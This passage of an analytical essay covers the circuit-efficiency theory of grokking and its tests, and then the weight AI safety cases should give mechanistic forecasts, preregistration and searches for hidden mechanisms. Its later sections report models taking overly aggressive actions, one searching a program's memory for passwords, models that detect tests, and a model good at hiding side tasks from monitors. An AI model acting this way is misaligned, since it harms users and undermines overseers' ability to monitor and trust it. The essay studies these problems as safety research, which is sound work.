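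Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain logit, however large the training set is. The memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10, plus 1 for every 50 examples. With 500 examples it needs 20, which is less than the generalizing circuit needs, but with 3,000 it needs 70. Both circuits need the same norm at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Grokking should happen well above this size and not well below it. This comparison doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, so changing the weight decay should not change the critical size, though it may change how long grokking takes.

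### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

So far, the theory has explained behavior that researchers had already seen. But if a critical size exists, a network that has grokked and is then trained further on a dataset smaller than that size should gradually return to memorizing, which is now the more efficient solution, and lose its ability to generalize. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. As far as they knew, nobody had reported it.

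Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The theory's predictions were more specific. Ungrokking should occur even if the researcher only removes examples. Test accuracy should drop sharply around one dataset size, rather than gradually as the dataset shrinks. The network's final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

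Near the critical size, the two circuits need about the same parameter norm to produce the same logits, and the theory allowed two outcomes. Training might end with one circuit, so the network would either grok or not. It might also end with a mixture of the two, so test accuracy would rise late in training but stop partway. Varma and colleagues called the second outcome semi-grokking and acknowledged that their theory did not strictly imply it.

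### Testing the four predictions

They tested the theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition with a modulus of 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs.

The first prediction concerned efficiency: as the training set grows, memorizing circuits need more parameter norm to produce a given logit, and generalizing circuits do not. To measure the two separately, the researchers needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. They trained others on large datasets and kept those in which the clock-like algorithm accounted for more than 95 percent of the size of the logits. For a given logit, the memorizing networks needed more norm when the dataset was larger, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. The norm needed varied considerably between random starting points.

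**Ungrokking at a threshold.** Networks that had perfectly learned all 12,769 pairs stayed accurate when training continued on a large enough subset of them. On smaller subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, even though the networks saw no new data. The transition between these outcomes was sharp. Ungrokking also occurred on many of nine other tasks.

**Independence from weight decay.** The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted. The same was true of most of the other tasks.

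**Semi-grokking** was hard to find, partly because grokking takes extremely long on small datasets and the critical size differs between random starting points. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one of their examples reached a test accuracy of 83 percent. Many others paused at middling accuracy, some for millions of passes through the data, before generalizing fully.

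The ungrokking results are the strongest test of the theory. Their derivation is short and has few adjustable parts, and without the theory there was little reason to expect a sharp threshold that weight decay does not move. The efficiency result tests the premise from which the critical size follows. If memorizing had not become less efficient with more data, the rest of the argument would have failed even if networks did ungrok.

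Semi-grokking was a less risky prediction because the theory could still have been true without it. Suppose a reader thinks semi-grokking is 50 percent likely if the theory is true and 5 percent likely otherwise. Finding it multiplies the odds on the theory by 10, whereas not finding it would only have roughly halved them (0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53). Varma and colleagues also guessed that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training. If so, the middling accuracy may be a long pause while training finds a better generalizing circuit, rather than the stable mixture they had described.

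Six runs in 200 is a small number, but doing 200 runs is a strength, because findings from fewer runs may not replicate. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, a 2026 study of a network with about 12,000 parameters, began with three findings from single runs, including that a graphics processor suppresses grokking. All three disappeared when the experiments used several random starting points.

One result fitted the theory less well. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of 70 percent, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the task, the two figures should have been similar. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. This explanation is reasonable, but they added it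 to fit the results.

They wrote that they knew of no other explanation of grokking that had produced such surprising predictions and had them confirmed, and added, "we have significant confidence in the explanation as a result". This is predictivist reasoning, and it is mostly sound here, although the paper is readers' only evidence that the predictions came before the results. The predictions were also highly novel, because they were about new training outcomes. But they were confident in the explanation as a whole, and later work has not treated all its parts equally.

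### Grokking with too little data

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) seemed to contradict the theory directly. The study used knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns partly from the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher had already grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113. The student was trained on the same operation modulo 107, with only 20 percent of the possible pairs. Trained alone, it had not generalized after 30,000 steps, but with the teacher it generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while its parameter norm kept rising.

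Singh and colleagues conclude that grokking can happen below the critical size, and that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to it. They list the 2023 theory among those their results contradict. How much their results affect that theory depends on three separate claims.

The first is about the critical size. Twenty percent of the pairs for a modulus of 107 is about 2,290 examples. Varma and colleagues thought the critical size for a modulus of 113 was below 1,500, or 12 percent of the pairs, and many of their networks generalized fully with 12 to 16 percent after training for millions of steps. So the student's training set was probably above the critical size in their sense, and grokking would have needed more training time. Manir and Rupa trained five one-layer transformers on 20 percent of the pairs for a modulus of 97. All of them grokked, but the earliest took 32,000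 steps, so an experimenter who stopped at 30,000 would have concluded that they never do. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) likewise found no grokking within its training budget at 25 percent of the data, with a modulus of 113.

The second claim is that the teacher changes the problem the student has to solve. The theory compares how efficiently two methods fit a set of right answers, but this student also has to match the teacher's probabilities, which contain information about addition that the labels alone do not. One could argue that matching these probabilities makes memorizing less efficient, because there is more to memorize. That would rescue the theory, but it would be an accommodation until someone measured the efficiency of both methods.

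The rising norm refutes the third claim, that grokking requires a falling norm, but the 2023 theory is about the norm needed to produce a *given* logit. Without weight decay, nothing in the loss stops the logits and weights from growing, whichever circuit is stronger. Singh and colleagues' loss function, StableMax, probably adds to this growth. The usual calculation of probabilities converts a logit of 10 to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before normalizing, but StableMax converts it to only 11, so the network needs much larger logits to give the same probability.

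The study does show that a network can grok without weight decay, at least with a teacher's help. That limits the theory, but Varma and colleagues had already called this the biggest limitation of their explanation in 2023, since earlier researchers had seen grokking without weight decay. They suggested that gradient descent itself has some similar preference for efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. They claimed only that efficiency was at least part of the explanation when weight decay is present.

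If two pressures favor the generalizing circuit, as they suggest, and each starts to do so at a different dataset size, then changing the strength of weight decay should move the critical size. It hardly moved, so for their suggestion to hold, either weight decay was much stronger than the other pressure in those experiments, or both start to favor the circuit at about the same size.

### What weight decay does

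Other researchers agree that weight decay helps but disagree about why. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), which introduced StableMax, argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss merely by scaling up its weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) credits the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights, which rises as the weights shrink. In its experiments, increasing this rate triggered grokking at chosen moments. The paper also raises the possibility that a network can shrink its weights because it has found a general solution, rather than the reverse.

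Both accounts can explain why a network that has memorized its data later generalizes, but neither gives an obvious reason why a network that already generalizes would stop when its training set shrinks. Ungrokking therefore favors the efficiency theory over these two accounts as complete explanations, though both could be right about part of what weight decay does.

In 2026 an experiment tested the influence of the norm directly. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on addition with a modulus of 59. Left alone, the networks grokked when their norm had fallen to about 54.6. The researchers then let identical networks memorize the data and held the norm at a fixed value for the rest of training:

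| Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 46.4 (15% lower) | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 (15% higher) | 13,426 |
| 71.0 (30% higher) | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, each extra 10 percent of norm roughly doubled the delay before grokking. Changing the learning rate had a much smaller effect, which counts against the effective learning rate as the main cause. At the highest norm, no network grokked before 20,000 steps. Truong and colleagues say that in an earlier report, where they trained for only 20,000 steps, they had wrongly concluded that grokking was prevented rather than delayed.

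This partly supports the norm-based account, because the norm clearly affects when grokking happens. But grokking does not require a particular norm or a falling norm. Circuit efficiency can still explain why these networks grok. If the total norm is fixed, a network gets larger logits by moving weight from a less efficient circuit to one that produces larger logits for the same norm. However, the theory did not predict the exponential delay, and the experiment did not measure the circuits' efficiency. The effect was also much weaker in a transformer with layer normalization, a common component that rescales activations and so makes the size of many weights irrelevant.

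Experiments on weight decay also support the theory. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. Without weight decay, none of five networks generalized within 15,000 passes through the data. All five generalized at each of four moderate strengths of weight decay, but at a higher strength the networks could not fit even their training data. Manir and Rupa also found that too little or too much weight decay prevents grokking.

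Sager and colleagues then compared nine learning rules, some of which replace the usual training signal with a distorted one. They measured how much of each network's weight was surplus, meaning that training could remove it without changing the answers on the training set. If weight decay drives grokking by removing surplus weight, less should remain in the networks that generalize. At the end of training, the average surplus was 5 to 9 for the rules that grokked and 26 to 135 for the rules that did not. The two groups were already separate after 2 percent of training, when every network had perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy.

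This failed as a general method of forecasting grokking when the researchers varied one setting within a single rule. Networks with very weak weight decay all grokked, although their early surplus of 31 was higher than that of some networks in the first comparison that never grokked. The surplus changed in the direction the theory implies, but no single threshold separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't.

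A low norm is not sufficient either, and grokking can be faster with a high one. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a training signal indicating which inputs belong together. In the best case, a network generalized 2.75 times as fast with the signal as without it, although the signal at least doubled the norm. When the researchers imposed the same changes in norm without the signal, none of 15 runs generalized. This resembles the result with a teacher. Information about the task's structure may help the generalizing circuit form sooner. The 2023 theory did not explain why that circuit develops slowly.

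Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They found that a network's internal representations improve gradually from early in training, while its final layer fits the training examples faster than those representations become useful for new ones. This agrees with the theory's assumption that generalization is slow. But Chou and colleagues also reexamined a well-known case of apparent grokking on images of handwritten digits, and attributed it to an unusual training setup that first damages the representations. Varma and colleagues had described that case as consistent with their theory, but they had not predicted it. The theory accommodated the case so easily that their agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

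Without weight decay, generalization may not last. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without it grokked while its norm rose, then lost its ability to generalize although training continued as before. The efficiency theory does not imply this collapse, which must have a cause other than a smaller dataset.

### Which part of the theory earned the credit

Philosophers face the same problem with theories that made good predictions and later turned out to be false. Some defend selective realism, the view that we should believe only the parts of a theory that were responsible for its novel successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Physicists abandoned the fluid, but selective realists argue that physicists kept the parts of the theory that had produced its successful predictions.

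Critics reply that false assumptions have also produced such predictions. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, who made a similar calculation, had both started from Bode's law, a supposed pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun. The law put the new planet at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but Neptune is at about 30 times.

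A selective realist can answer that Bode's law deserves no credit. The forecast depended on Newton's theory of gravity but not much on the distance, since a nearer and lighter planet in the same direction would have pulled on Uranus in much the same way. This suggests that it is useful to change one assumption at a time and see whether the prediction still follows.

The procedure does not always protect the true parts. In 1596, Johannes Kepler proposed that a force in the Sun pushes the planets around. He later argued from such a force that the Sun must rotate, and observers of sunspots soon confirmed that it does. His argument relied on a force that does not exist. The philosopher Leconte therefore concludes that predictive success shows only that some part of a theory is true, without showing which.

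Applied to the grokking theory, the procedure separates claims that the 2023 paper presented together:

| Claim | Which 2023 predictions needed it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing costs more norm as data grow, and generalizing does not | Efficiency | Measured in 2023; later studies did not repeat the measurement |
| Training favors memorizing below some dataset size and generalizing above it | Ungrokking, semi-grokking | Well supported, but the size depends on the starting point |
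| Weight decay creates this preference | None, if something else can create it | Supported where weight decay is present; not necessary for grokking |
| Generalizing circuits develop more slowly | Semi-grokking | Supported, with the cause still uncertain |

Ungrokking would follow from a penalty on any measure of complexity that rises with the number of memorized examples and stays constant for a general rule. That measure could be the norm, the number of neurons in use or something else. So the most striking prediction supports competition between a simpler and a more complex solution much more than it supports the norm as the measure of complexity. The evidence for the norm comes mainly from the less striking measurement of efficiency, and now also from the experiments that held the norm fixed.

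The ungrokking result provides even less evidence about how the circuits work. Varma and colleagues did not know what algorithm a memorizing network uses. To measure its contribution in a mixed network, they subtracted the clock-like part of the logits and used the remainder. Their predictions would have been the same for any algorithm with the right efficiency. In the indirect-object case, new tests supported the claims about the heads better than the claims about the algorithm, whereas here the successful predictions did not involve particular components.

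Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed in 1952 how to claim credit more carefully. They held the voltage across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fiber at fixed values, measured the resulting currents, and fitted equations for how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane. They then calculated from these equations that a nerve impulse should travel at 18.8 meters per second. The measured speed was 21.2 meters per second. They had not used this speed to fit the equations, so coming within about 11 percent of it was a successful prediction.

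Hodgkin and Huxley based their equations on a picture of charged particles that move within the membrane and let potassium through when four of them are in the right place. They chose four partly for convenience, although five or six might have fitted slightly better. They warned that the equations' success was not evidence for this picture. The calculation of speed used only the relation between voltage and the flow of ions, so any molecular mechanism that produced the same relation would have given the same answer. Other researchers had to study the membrane's proteins to find out how the ions get through.

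Someone could test the role of weight decay in ungrokking just as directly by taking a network that has grokked and continuing to train it on a few hundred pairs without weight decay. If only weight decay favors the more efficient circuit, the network should keep generalizing. If gradient descent by itself also favors that circuit, the network should still ungrok, though perhaps much more slowly, so the experiment would need to run for millions of steps.

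## How much weight a safety argument should give each kind of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. Engineers have since written them for cars, health care and tall buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies for advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research topic in 2024.

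A safety case needs an argument connecting its test results to its claim of safety. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published outline for omitting this argument and putting evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A mechanistic hypothesis can help make that connection when a developer has tested a model in some conditions and wants to release it in others.

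Suppose a company has built an office assistant that can delete files, and claims that it will always ask first unless the user has already given permission. It asked every time in thousands of tests. But the testers worked in English, in sessions of up to an hour, and customers will use it for days at a time in many languages. The company's argument might go like this:

1. In short English sessions, the assistant asked before every deletion.
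2. It asked because deletion depends on an internal signal that only the user's permission switches on.
3. The signal works the same way in long sessions and in other languages.
4. So the assistant will ask in those sessions too.

Without steps 2 and 3, the company can only hope that the assistant will keep behaving as it did in the tests. The hypothesis in step 2 identifies what has to stay the same. But the conclusion needs both steps, and good evidence for step 2 may be poor evidence for step 3.

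### What a successful forecast adds

Suppose the company's analysts also think that once permission has switched the signal on, it stays on until the session ends. This implies an odd failure in which a user lets the assistant delete one file, later asks it to tidy a different folder, and it deletes files there without asking. Nobody has tried this. The analysts write down their prediction, another team runs the test, and the assistant fails as predicted.

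A reviewer had given the hypothesis a probability of 20 percent, and thought the failure 90 percent likely if it was true. Her updated probability should also depend on how likely the failure would have been if the hypothesis was false, given all the behavioral test results. She might have put this at 30 percent if the assistant had often misapplied other instructions from earlier in a session, but at 2 percent if it had kept such instructions to their proper scope in thousands of tests.

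| Chance of the failure if the hypothesis is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis if the failure occurs | If it does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% | 3% |
| 2% | 45 | 92% | 2% |

In the last row, for example, her odds rise from 1:4 to 45:4. The same forecast by the same analysts multiplies her odds by fifteen times as much as in the row above, because behavioral testing gave so little reason to expect the failure.

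Small probabilities like 2 percent are hard to justify, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising the estimate from 2 percent to 5 would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 92 percent to 82. The reviewer should therefore get the estimate before the test, from people who know the behavioral results but have no stake in the hypothesis.

Suppose a different analyst started from the failure, after a customer complained about it, and proposed the same persistent signal. If the assistant had asked for permission again, the analyst would have proposed a signal that resets after each task. Because he would have found an explanation to fit whatever happened, the fit should not change the reviewer's confidence in his explanation.

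The failure is still evidence against every account on which the assistant would have asked, so it makes the persistent signal more likely relative to the resetting one. It doesn't favor the persistent signal over the other accounts he could have written for the same failure, such as that the assistant loses track of which folder the permission covered. If there are dozens of these, he should have given his hypothesis a prior probability well below 20 percent.

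### From the forecast to the deployment claim

A forecast can succeed without testing the part of the hypothesis that the safety case needs. The assistant fails as forecast if the signal persists and is enough to cause a deletion, but the safety case depends on the company's claim that nothing else causes one.

Suppose the reviewer's original 20 percent was made up of 12 percent for the signal being the only route to deletion and 8 percent for there being another route as well. The failure is equally likely under both versions, so observing it raises their probabilities by the same factor. When the total reaches 92 percent, the first is at 55 percent and the second at 37 percent. To tell them apart, the analysts would have to suppress the signal and then try to get files deleted in every way they can think of.

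Even a reviewer who is nearly sure of a mechanism may have learned little about deployment. If the forecast bears on the deployment claim D only through the hypothesis H, then:

change in P(D) = change in P(H) × [P(D | H) − P(D | not H)]

Suppose she gives the claim that the assistant will ask before deleting files in Japanese sessions a probability of 95 percent if the hypothesis is true and 70 percent if it is false. Raising the probability of the hypothesis from 20 to 92 percent then raises the probability of the claim by 18 points, from 75 to 93 percent. If she doubts that the signal works in Japanese, and so gives the claim only 75 percent even if the hypothesis is true, the same increase in the hypothesis's probability raises the claim's by less than 4 points.

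Such doubts are reasonable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that researchers linked to a model's refusals by studying its activations on chats, but that did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. But the causal variable that Huang and colleagues found with familiar names still predicted errors very well with Chinese names. A reviewer cannot assume either outcome, so the most useful predictions are about conditions close to those of deployment. One correct prediction about Japanese sessions would support the company's claim more than several about English sessions.

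### Whether forecasts from internals can transfer

Some critics think that mechanistic forecasts will rarely transfer to new conditions, however well researchers test them. The 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* bases this view on computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. The essay suggests that ecosystems are irreducible, and that advanced AI agents interacting with their surroundings probably will be too. The most efficient way to predict such an agent would then be to run it in the exact environment where people will use it.

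The essay makes an exception for coarse predictions, which can be reliable in new conditions but are limited in scope. A commenter replied that coarse predictions may be all that safety requires. Someone who knew roughly how the chess program AlphaZero searches for winning positions could forecast that it will win, even though nobody can forecast its moves without running it.

Sharkey and colleagues are more hopeful. Their goals for the field include predicting how models will act in unseen situations and when they will acquire new abilities. They say that research on mechanisms rests on the hypothesis that networks generalize because they handle new inputs with the same computation they use for old ones. If so, someone who understands that computation knows something about how the network handles both. They add that the field is still far from most of its goals.

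The company's claim is compatible with irreducibility because it covers one kind of action, not every word the assistant will write. But the comparison with AlphaZero is too generous, because a forecast that AlphaZero will win can survive a few bad moves, whereas one unauthorized deletion would refute the claim that the assistant always asks. Shared computation is also a better reason to expect transfer where the model still performs well, and a safety case is mostly concerned with inputs where it doesn't. Huang and colleagues could forecast errors because the usual variable often did not work on the prompts the model got wrong.

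### Mechanisms that nobody has found

Safety cases often depend on the claim that a model lacks some harmful mechanism, such as one for deceiving its overseers. No number of successful predictions about known mechanisms can establish this, because the harmful mechanism could be in a part of the network that none of the predictions involved.

Some interpretability researchers doubt that their field will ever provide highly reliable evidence that a model lacks a particular mechanism. An analyst who finds no deception circuit may have missed one, and nobody knows whether she would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to be sure there is none. Superposition and errors in the available tools also make it hard to measure what share she has understood.

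One proposed solution is to run only the part of the model that analysts understand. But a component can carry more information than its label describes, and isolating part of a network can change what it does. The isolated indirect-object circuit gave correct answers on prompts where the full model did poorly, because ablating the rest of the model had removed a misleading signal.

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence that nothing is there, and its strength depends on how often the search would succeed if there were something to find. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a network contains a harmful mechanism. If the search would find such a mechanism half the time and never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers her probability to 5.3 percent. If it would find the mechanism nine times in ten, her probability falls to 1.1 percent.

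Researchers can measure that rate by training models to have a known harmful mechanism and giving them to analysts who do not know what it is. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using models with known properties, called model organisms, to check interpretability hypotheses in general. The measured rate may be too optimistic, because a mechanism planted with brief extra training could be easier to find than one that developed over the whole of training, and it gives no evidence about models that have learned to hide.

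Behavioral tests have the same weakness, since a model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends. So doubts about whether a search can show absence are a reason to claim less from internal evidence, not to ignore it. A search of the model's internals is most useful when it would probably catch what the behavioral tests miss.

### After further training

The company will probably not release the model that its analysts studied, because it now knows about the persistent signal and will train the assistant to ask again for each folder. This training may make the signal reset, or it may teach the assistant to check the folder's name in some other way and leave the signal unchanged. The forecast that gave the reviewer most of her confidence was about the model before this training.

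Further training can also make the tools inaccurate. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* examined sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into directions, called features, that researchers hope correspond to single concepts. An autoencoder trained on one small model reconstructed the activations of another, separately trained model worse than a constant average would have. The two models represented similar features in coordinates that differed by a rotation, and correcting for the rotation restored the autoencoder's accuracy. The paper reports that checkpoints of a single training run also differ in this way. A monitor built on an earlier checkpoint might therefore read the wrong directions, even if the mechanism has not changed.

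Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that researchers working on safety cases for advanced AI have concentrated on the moment of release, whereas in other industries a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. They compare the AI approach to arguing that an aircraft is safe because it did not crash in tests, rather than because of how engineers designed it.

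The company should keep its forecasts and test them again after each round of training. A repeated forecast is weak evidence for the original hypothesis, because everyone now expects it to succeed. But it is good evidence about whether the mechanism is still there, if the old mechanism would pass the test and its likely replacements would fail.

### Showing that the forecast came first

All of this assumes the reviewer knows which results came after the hypothesis. Preregistration is the usual way to show this. Several studies from 2026 have unusually complete records, although not all of them are about circuits.

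*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which is about why merged models collapse, attached a confidence to each of 14 predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Stated confidences let a reader check whether predictions made with 80 percent confidence come true about 80 percent of the time.

The four failures show that the researchers registered some risky predictions, but not how risky each successful one was. The reviewer therefore still needs a likelihood ratio for the forecast her argument depends on.

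*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) is closer to circuit research. The researchers looked for internal directions that control whether language models write a plus or minus sign in mathematics. For each model, they fixed the layers to test, the method for finding a direction, and six predictions with numerical pass marks before computing any results on the held-out data. They then tested each prediction once, and the paper reports the ones that failed.

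*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, has a separate category for predictions that its instruments could not score, so that nobody could count them as successes. Its list of registered predictions also includes a failed prediction from an early pilot. The researchers trained more networks for a later replication and have not looked at the results.

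The summary table in *The Agent Knew* (2026), which forecasts the actions of AI agents from their internal states, lists the registered tests that succeeded and leaves the failed ones to an online repository. Someone who read only the paper would overestimate how often the method works. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every registered prediction with its outcome, and uses "post hoc" for any claim that the researchers formulated after seeing the result. The frozen plans and predictions are public, except for ten files.

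The date when a plan was frozen can be uncertain. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), the researchers froze their plan on their own computers and published a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They note that this shows the file has not changed since they computed the hash, but not when they computed it. They also made 44 amendments between the first and second frozen versions, many in response to results from development. A developer could avoid the uncertainty about the date by sending the hash to a regulator or public registry before the test.

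### What preregistration cannot fix

A correct prediction is worthless as evidence if it could not have failed, even if it was registered in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four numerical thresholds in advance for its description of a small network. One measured the difference between the weights in the description and those in the network, but the researcher had built the description from the network's own weights, so the difference had to be zero. Two others compared predicted effects with measured ones, and the method of prediction guaranteed that they would match apart from small numerical errors. Only the threshold for behavior really tested the description, and the result missed it by a factor of 1.74. The paper explains all this, but a safety case that reported only "three of four registered thresholds passed" would be very misleading, even though the statement is accurate.

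A registered test can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers often score an explanation of a feature by asking a language model whether the marked tokens in short texts fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in one widely used collection, the examples that did not fit usually had more marks than those that did. A rule based only on the number of marks, given how many the non-fitting examples had, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations and 0.5 for chance.

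Chen then found a rule that did not need that number, froze it and registered a test on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a smaller set of features from another model, the comparison was inconclusive. The test on the 500 features was a successful prediction on new data by a rule that used no explanation, so a high score on these tests is little evidence that an explanation is right, whether or not somebody forecast the score.

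Preregistration also cannot prevent fraud. Dellsén sees an advantage for accommodation here, because nobody has a motive to fake data for a hypothesis that does not exist yet. Learning that researchers built a hypothesis around the data should therefore raise our confidence that the data are accurate, and accurate data support the hypothesis better. The argument applies only if the person assessing the evidence is not already certain whether the data were faked.

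Dellsén accepts that prediction has advantages too, and he thinks the two kinds of evidence complement each other, especially in politically contested fields. For instance, when scientists adjust a climate model to match old temperature records, even determined skeptics cannot reasonably say that the scientists faked those records to fit the model.

Gathering data before anyone has proposed a mechanism protects against bias less for a developer than for a climate scientist. The company's analysts had no mechanism to defend when they gathered their first test results, but the company already wanted to show that its assistant was safe, which gave them a motive to shade the data. Old data are more trustworthy if they came from somebody with no interest in the conclusion, or if they recorded something embarrassing to the company, such as customers' complaints. For new data, the analysts can write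 the forecast and have an outside team run the test without telling it which result they expect. This keeps the advantage of prediction and removes most of the opportunity for manipulation.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU AI Act, which Mahale quotes as amended in 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assesses the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. Another article of the Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements.

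None of these passages mentions circuits or distinguishes predicted evidence from fitted evidence. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic without claiming anything about its internal components. But Mahale thinks mechanistic interpretability is the obvious source for such descriptions, and a provider that files a circuit claim is asking the authorities to rely on that claim.

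Mahale proposes accepting such a claim only if at least 80 percent of defensible analyses lead to it, or 90 or 95 percent under stricter versions. For the indirect-object circuit, the figure was 41 percent. The threshold is a sensible minimum, but it only tests whether analyses agree. Every analyst might give the same description of a circuit and be wrong about how the system will treat an unfamiliar applicant. A filing would be more informative if it also included a dated forecast about inputs unlike those the analysts had used, and the result of testing it.

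Otherwise the documents may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what the developer already believed.

### How a developer's own evidence would rate

System cards show how developers form hypotheses about their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview analyzes cases in which the model took overly aggressive actions, and the internal representations behind them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output, and picked out the features that mattered, which had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral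 wrongdoing".

*Split Personality* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) recounts a case in which a model searched a running program's memory for passwords and similar secrets even though features for security risks and policy violations were active. The card proposes that such features have a "dual role": weak activation makes the forbidden action more likely by making it more salient, while strong activation triggers a separate process that works against it.

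The labels are accommodations, because researchers choose a label to fit the texts on which a feature is active. The claim that these features contributed to the aggressive actions is also an accommodation if the researchers selected the features by their estimated effect on those same actions. Strengthening or weakening a feature and watching what the model does is a new intervention, and it can be a good test if the researchers say beforehand which way the behavior will change.

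The claim of a dual role most needs a record of predictions made in advance, because it can explain either effect of strengthening the features. Bad behavior might fall because the model's awareness of wrongdoing restrains it, or rise because the features suggest the behavior to the model. Unless someone predicted the reversal, the explanation could have been adjusted to fit almost any result.

The explanation may still be true, and it is easy to turn into a prediction. The researchers could use these cases to estimate how active the features must be before their effect reverses, record the estimate, and then check whether the effect reverses at about the same activation level in cases of a different kind. If it did, that would be hard to explain without something like the proposed mechanism.

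*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes another starting point that OpenAI has used. Researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave, and selected the features whose activity had changed the most. This too fits the hypothesis to misbehavior already seen. The researchers would be making a prediction if they used the same features to forecast which of several new fine-tuned models will misbehave, before anyone has tested those models.

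Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 discusses analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on whether the behavioral results can be trusted. This is a more modest use than proving that the model is safe, and probably the right one for evidence of this strength. The card also raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The estimate therefore changed because of observed behavior rather than a discovery about a mechanism.

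However, safety arguments may increasingly need good internal evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers will often have to ask for information that papers leave out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, had two people examine the titles and abstracts of 30 interpretability papers, and neither found a section devoted to the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims. They want researchers to list those assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. A reviewer of a safety case could ask the following:

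1. Which part of the hypothesis does the safety claim need? Evidence that a component can cause an action is not evidence that nothing else can.
2. Which results did the analysts use to build or revise the hypothesis, and who outside the company can confirm the date of each forecast?
3. How likely was each forecast result if the hypothesis was false? Could a simple rule that ignores the hypothesis have done as well?
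4. How many other hypotheses, settings and forecasts did the analysts or their AI agents try, and where are the failures?
5. How do the test conditions differ from those of deployment, and has any forecast succeeded across that difference?
6. If the claim is that a harmful mechanism is absent, how often has the same search found one that somebody had planted?
7. Which version of the model did the analysts study, what training came afterward, and did they repeat the tests?
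8. Who ran the tests, and did they know which result the developer wanted?
9. Which assumption would do the most damage to the safety case if it were wrong, and what would the developer do then?
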